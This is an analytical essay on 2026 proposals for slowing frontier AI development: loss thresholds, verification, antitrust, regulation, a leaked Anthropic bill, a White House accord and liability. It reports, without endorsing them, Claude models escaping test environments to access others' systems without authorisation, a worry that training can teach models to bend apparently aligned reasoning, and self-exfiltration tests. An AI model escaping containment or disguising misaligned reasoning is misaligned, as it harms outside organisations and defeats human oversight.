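Perplexity has one clear advantage over computing power, the measure the Future of Life Institute suggested in 2023. Labs keep getting more from the same computers, and a limit on computing power would miss those gains. But perplexity misses everything that happens after pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observed that OpenAI's curve shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 would have allowed nearly everything OpenAI achieved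 in that time. Mowshowitz still thought the measure useful and urged Anthropic to publish its own figures.

### Kaplan's reply

On 4 December, Anthropic published its loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) and offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool. But he argues that a limit based on loss would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game and push labs towards more reinforcement learning.

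His best evidence is that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the early reasoning model o1, have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. The difference came from training after pretraining, especially reinforcement learning. If labs could no longer improve pretraining, they would put more effort into this later training, and Kaplan warns that this "may be a more dangerous path". Pachocki had described a related danger in September, when he wrote that training a model hard enough on difficult objectives can teach it to bend its apparently aligned reasoning to reach the goal.

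The labs' numbers aren't comparable either, because each company tests on its own code. A loss of 0.80 at Anthropic might mean something different from 0.80 at OpenAI. Each lab could still set a limit relative to its own earlier models. That would show whether the lab was speeding up or slowing down, but not whether two labs had stopped at the same level. Kaplan's objections are strongest against a limit based on loss alone. Pachocki had allowed for other measurements, so the two men mostly disagree about how much a limit should depend on loss.

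### Who would check

As Constantin pointed out, OpenAI didn't specify in its November statement where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed it or what would happen to a lab that didn't. Anthropic has set a stricter standard. In a passage quoted in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, it wrote that a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". Labs in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each verify that the others had stopped. OpenAI's proposal has only an outline of what would trigger a pause and what would lift it, and it has no adjudicator.

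The labs have partial answers. Altman and Brockman tie the first threshold to whether people can still monitor what models do, and say society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. In September, Pachocki had suggested that third-party auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce the standards. Kaplan again proposes embedded evaluators. A lab has little reason to rely on a rival that measures itself on its own private code, so embedded evaluators would answer much of the objection if every lab admitted them.

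None of these answers includes a penalty for cheating. If the labs are in an assurance game, they may not need one, because cheating brings them nothing they want. But if some of them value a commercial lead more than a joint slowdown, evaluators could expose their cheating and still might not stop it.

### Whether antitrust law allows it

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans agreements that restrain trade. Lawfare explains that courts treat some of these agreements, such as price fixing, as automatically illegal. They judge most others by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. Coordinated pausing is a hard case because a court may see it as direct competitors deciding together when to bring products to market, and its main benefit is safety, which is not obviously a benefit to competition.

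By 21 September, a lawsuit had accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI of illegally coordinating a slowdown that could harm paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Even a failed lawsuit can make lawyers reluctant to let rival labs talk to each other.

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Pachocki's proposal suggests a way round the problem, because each lab would adopt the limits individually. Section 1 applies to agreements, not to decisions that companies make independently. Altman weakened that defence when he said he hoped the field could agree to "common limits". Still, if a lab publishes its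 own limit and lets evaluators confirm it, its rivals get much of the assurance that a contract would give them, so the labs could do a good deal before they get any exemption.

### Who gains from a joint slowdown

The request for an exemption has also made critics doubt the labs' motives. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both more safety rules and permission to agree on limits, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Amodei's essay gives these critics some support, because he writes that coordinated pacing would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which a leading company would want.

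The labs answer by pointing to what they have given up. Altman and Brockman say that OpenAI's September halt came "at a real competitive cost", and Pachocki notes that publishing the loss curve shows competitors more clearly where the company stands. These disadvantages are real, but a company might accept them to get a rule that protects it for years.

Whether a slowdown protects the leading lab depends on its design. If every lab has to halve its speed, the order stays the same and newcomers take twice as long to catch up. A fixed ceiling on capability lets the others close the gap, because the leader reaches it first and has to wait. OpenAI's thresholds work this way, at least until the leader shows that its safeguards are good enough to move on. The limits on the rate of progress in Amodei's second step are more open to the criticism that they shield the leader from competition.

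## Leaders who want regulation or market pressure instead of a pause

Unlike a voluntary slowdown, a law that bound every frontier lab would let a regulator punish labs that cheated, and it would not require an agreement between rivals that could be challenged under antitrust law. Altman and Amodei have asked Congress for rules since 2023, though the rules they want have varied a lot. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, thinks each lab should set its own pace because customers and courts already give labs reason to be careful.

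### What the labs have asked for

Altman's first request was among the strictest. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, he proposed a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capability and could take the licence away. Such an agency could stop a lab from training a model at all. Labs would also have to meet safety standards, including a test of whether a model could copy itself and escape onto the internet, and independent auditors would check that they did.

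Amodei testified to the same subcommittee that July. He compared the models of the near future to cars and aeroplanes, and wanted them to pass safety tests, some run by outsiders, before release. Anthropic later asked for less, backing laws in California, New York and Illinois that focus on transparency, such as disclosing safety procedures and reporting serious incidents. In June 2026 Amodei explained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have missed the real dangers. This explanation is reasonable but incomplete, because he had asked for more than disclosure in 2023. He comes closer to a full explanation when he writes that such measures "have felt like all that was possible".

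The June essay returns to the comparison with aeroplanes and proposes mandatory testing for models above a threshold of computing power. The tests would cover four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. Either a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects would run them. The government could then block or reverse a release.

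Hassabis has proposed a standards body funded by the industry. An industry-funded body can still have power over its funders. American stockbrokers pay for the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which can fine them and bar them from the business. But most brokers are legally required to belong to it, and an AI standards body would need similar legal backing before it could delay a model that one of its funders wanted to release.

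OpenAI called for a federal framework in September 2026. Until Congress passes one, OpenAI writes its own safety cases before large training runs and doesn't need a regulator's approval to go ahead.

Amodei asked for the most on 30 November. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out what he wants from any federal law:

1. Labs would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or started using one internally. They would disclose serious incidents and share sensitive details with evaluators or regulators.
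2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models. The government could block training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable, under a defined administrative process.
3. Every frontier lab would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement. For example, a lab might have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve its successors.
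5. The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

In June, Amodei had asked only for power over deployment. The power to block training and internal use is the important addition, because a lab can run a dangerous model on its own servers without selling it.

Anthropic has voluntarily taken some steps of this kind. It now waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research on improving future ones. If Anthropic finished a new model every four months, that wait would slow the cycle by about a tenth at most. In a bigger step, it has also delayed training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment work. This looks like a small unilateral pause, although Anthropic's chief executive calls pausing infeasible.

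The table compares these requests with a draft bill that Anthropic was circulating privately in October.

| Proposal | Who would check | What the government could stop |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, May 2023 | Licensing agency and independent auditors | Training and release |
| Amodei, July 2023 | Outside testers, including government experts | Release |
| Amodei, June 2026 | Agency or authorised private testers | Release |
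| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | Evaluators who certify themselves | Release or use, if a federal court agrees |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Agency or licensed testers, and embedded evaluators | Training, internal use and release |

### The leaked Anthropic bill

Politico published the confidential draft of Anthropic's AI safety bill on 16 October 2026. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the government could block a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk had to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to make the case to a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

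Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. It would have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noticed that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm of not blocking a model.

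Under the private draft, evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that they would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. In June, Amodei had wanted the government to authorise and inspect evaluators. Anthropic's framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, had called for standards for evaluators and for "regulatory authority with teeth". The draft was weaker than Anthropic's public position on both points.

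As a federal law, the draft would also have preempted, or overridden, the California, New York and Illinois laws that Anthropic had helped to pass, but not state laws on child safety and civil rights. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July, did much the same at that point. But Anthropic's draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risks, according to Hashim. Calvin concluded that getting a court order against a frontier model would probably be harder under the draft than under existing law.

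Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, responded to a weekend of criticism by saying that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him describing the draft as a translation of Anthropic's public framework into legislative language. He said it left out some things the company wanted, partly because the ideas on pacing were so new. That explains why the draft has no speed limits, but not why it lets evaluators certify themselves, since the framework had asked for standards.

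Hashim offers a more sympathetic explanation, that Anthropic was protecting itself after a "capricious executive branch" had targeted it. That would be a good reason to want a judge between the company and the Commerce Department, but a much weaker excuse for a clause that points the judge to the harm on only one side.

Six weeks later, Amodei had changed his position considerably. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, he wrote that any federal bill should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. He added that companies that comply with the law should still be open to lawsuits. This is closer to his position in 2025, when he publicly fought an attempt to block state AI laws without replacing them with federal rules. The revised bill will show whether Anthropic's lobbyists are asking for the same thing.

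### OpenAI and California's SB 1047

OpenAI's August 2024 response to SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, is well documented. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and eventually hire outside auditors. It would also have let the state's attorney general sue them.

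Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, to oppose it. He argued that such rules should come from the federal government and that the bill could drive engineers and companies out of California. Wiener replied that he too would prefer a federal law but that Congress had not passed one, and pointed out that the letter did not criticise any provision of the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

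SB 1047 was much less strict than the licensing Altman had requested fifteen months earlier. OpenAI may have sincerely preferred a single federal rule to fifty state ones, but Congress was not passing one, so in practice OpenAI was opposing the strongest American safety rule that had a chance of becoming law.

Anthropic was more constructive and asked for amendments, including limits on the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. After Wiener accepted several of them, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The leaked 2026 draft shows the same reluctance to let officials act early. The companies still disagree about state laws. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* covers a Massachusetts proposal to have independent evaluators assess large developers' models for catastrophic risks every four months.

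### The charge of regulatory capture

In September 2026, Sacks called pacing a bid for regulatory capture. He had made the same complaint in October 2025, when, as Trump's AI adviser, he accused Anthropic of using fear to win rules that would hurt start-ups. The worry has a sound economic basis, because much of the cost of audits, licences and evaluators is the same for small and large developers. A compliance programme costing $50 million a year would take 0.1% of the revenue of a lab that earns $50 billion, but half the revenue of one that earns $100 million.

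The labs reply that their proposals spare small companies. Altman told the senators in 2023 that new rules should not burden start-ups and open-source projects below a high capability threshold. Amodei replied to Sacks that Anthropic had supported an exemption in California's law for companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and that many start-ups were its customers. This is a good answer for small firms that build on other companies' models, but a weaker one for a newcomer that wants to train its own frontier model. Such a company could cross the computing threshold in Amodei's June proposal long before its revenue matched a rival's.

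The leaked bill is poor evidence that Anthropic wants regulation to shut out competitors. A company with that aim would want strict rules and expensive licences, whereas Anthropic's draft had self-certified evaluators and a department that could block very little. Mowshowitz, quoted by Hashim, suggested that Anthropic feared government enforcement against itself more than it worried about whether the government could enforce rules against everyone. That would be a different kind of self-interest, and the draft is better evidence for it.

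### Trump and the White House accord

President Trump has pushed back against new AI safety rules and wants the companies to police themselves. On 29 September 2026 he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk, Pichai, Brockman and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. ("Super intelligence" is the term that Trump ordered federal agencies to use for AI that day.)

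Under the accord, as Mascellino describes it, each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure the models don't hack other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks again. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

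Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The accord creates no legal duties, so a company that released a model despite its auditor finding a serious fault would break a promise but not the law. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". Trump also plans a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

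Basu notes that on the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI's leadership had dismissed safety warnings from its own staff months before the first hack. Nobody made the executives act on those warnings. A determined board committee could do that, but an outside auditor with no legal powers probably could not.

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised AI legislation. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the administration would veto anything they enacted. Amodei can therefore ask for strict regulation, including a government power to block training, with little risk of facing it while Trump is president. The delay to Anthropic's next model is better evidence that he means it, because the delay hurts the company immediately.

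### Zuckerberg and Huang on market pressure

Two weeks before he signed the accord, Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown. He wrote on X on 15 September that "people won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them", which gives labs a strong incentive to align their models (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, 2026). He also argued that labs face "significant liability" if their models cause harm (ABC News, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026). In his view, every lab has the responsibility and the incentive to move at whatever pace lets it train its models safely.

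His example was Muse, an AI agent that Meta had launched earlier that month after holding it back for several months to make it safer. "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would," he wrote. That is a fair criticism of leaders who offer to slow down only if their rivals do. But Muse is a product for customers, where the incentive he describes should be strongest. Delaying a release also doesn't necessarily slow the training of the next model.

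In a remark that received less attention, Zuckerberg also said that committing the "significant majority" of computing power to serving people, instead of racing towards recursive self-improvement, was one of the best ways to develop AI safely. If Meta keeps to this, it will voluntarily do some of what Amodei wants a legal speed limit to achieve. Outsiders would need access to Meta's computing records to know whether it has.

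Huang made a similar argument the same day, at a conference held by the software company Salesforce. He said that a company should pause and fix its product if it notices the product is unsafe, but that otherwise companies should "run as fast as they can". He called choosing between speed and safety a "false choice". Huang does not run a frontier lab, but Nvidia sells the chips on which labs train their models, so a slowdown would probably reduce its sales. That doesn't make him wrong, but his rule applies only once a company has noticed a danger, and companies have less time to notice dangers when they move as fast as possible.

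Amodei said at the same event that even if AI were frozen, companies would be using perhaps 5% or 10% of the technology's possible value. If he is right, customers could still gain plenty from existing models during a slowdown, so slowing down would probably hurt labs less in the market.

### Who pays when outsiders are harmed

Customer demand protects people mainly from failures that customers notice and care about. A criminal who uses an AI agent to break into a bank, for example, may be a satisfied customer because the agent follows instructions well.

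Zuckerberg's argument also mostly didn't apply to the incidents of 2026. In four cases Anthropic reported, for example, Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation, according to Mascellino. Customers were not choosing between models when the damage occurred, though they could still punish a careless company by leaving.

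Investors, at least, showed little sign of doing so. Basu writes that on 29 September, after a summer of such disclosures, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion. A high valuation reflects many things besides safety, but Altman's statement that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions" is more telling, because he seems to expect that public shareholders would make such decisions harder.

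Courts can hold labs liable for some of the harm that customers ignore. The victim of a hack can sue a lab that failed to take reasonable care, even if the lab never sold the model. But the victim has to find out where the attack came from and prove that the lab was at fault, and the lab has to be able to pay.

These limits can make a precaution worth much less to a company than to society. Suppose a precaution reduces the probability of a $500 billion disaster by one percentage point. Society should be willing to spend up to $5 billion on it (1% × $500 billion). If victims would have a 50% chance of winning in court and the company could pay at most $100 billion, the precaution would save the company only $500 million in expected liability (1% × 50% × $100 billion).

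For small harms, victims usually win and the company can pay in full, so the two amounts are nearly equal and Zuckerberg's argument works well. It works less well for the catastrophes that prompted calls for a slowdown, such as the botnet that Amodei feared in September, which could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

In November, Amodei said that liability alone could not ensure safety and asked for regulation as well. Mowshowitz agrees, because "the incentives do not line up". Liability and regulation also work better together, because more victims would learn whom to sue if the law made labs report incidents.

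### Microsoft's reservations

Satya Nadella, chief executive of Microsoft, and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, welcome careful pacing with reservations. Nadella objects to a few labs leading it. That might worry him because Microsoft is not among the six signatories of the White House accord, who agreed to establish standards together. He is not neutral, since Microsoft builds its own models and held about 27% of OpenAI after that company's restructuring in October 2025. Still, his objection is a reason to prefer that a public regulator, rather than the leading labs, set the pace.

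Suleyman objects to how rivals build their models. In August 2025 he argued against building AI that seems conscious, and that November he proposed "humanist superintelligence" as an alternative, meaning highly capable systems with limited autonomy that stay under human control. In December he said Microsoft would stop developing any system that could escape its control. If he is right about design, slowing every lab by half would only delay the danger, and a regulator would also have to limit how much autonomy labs give their models.
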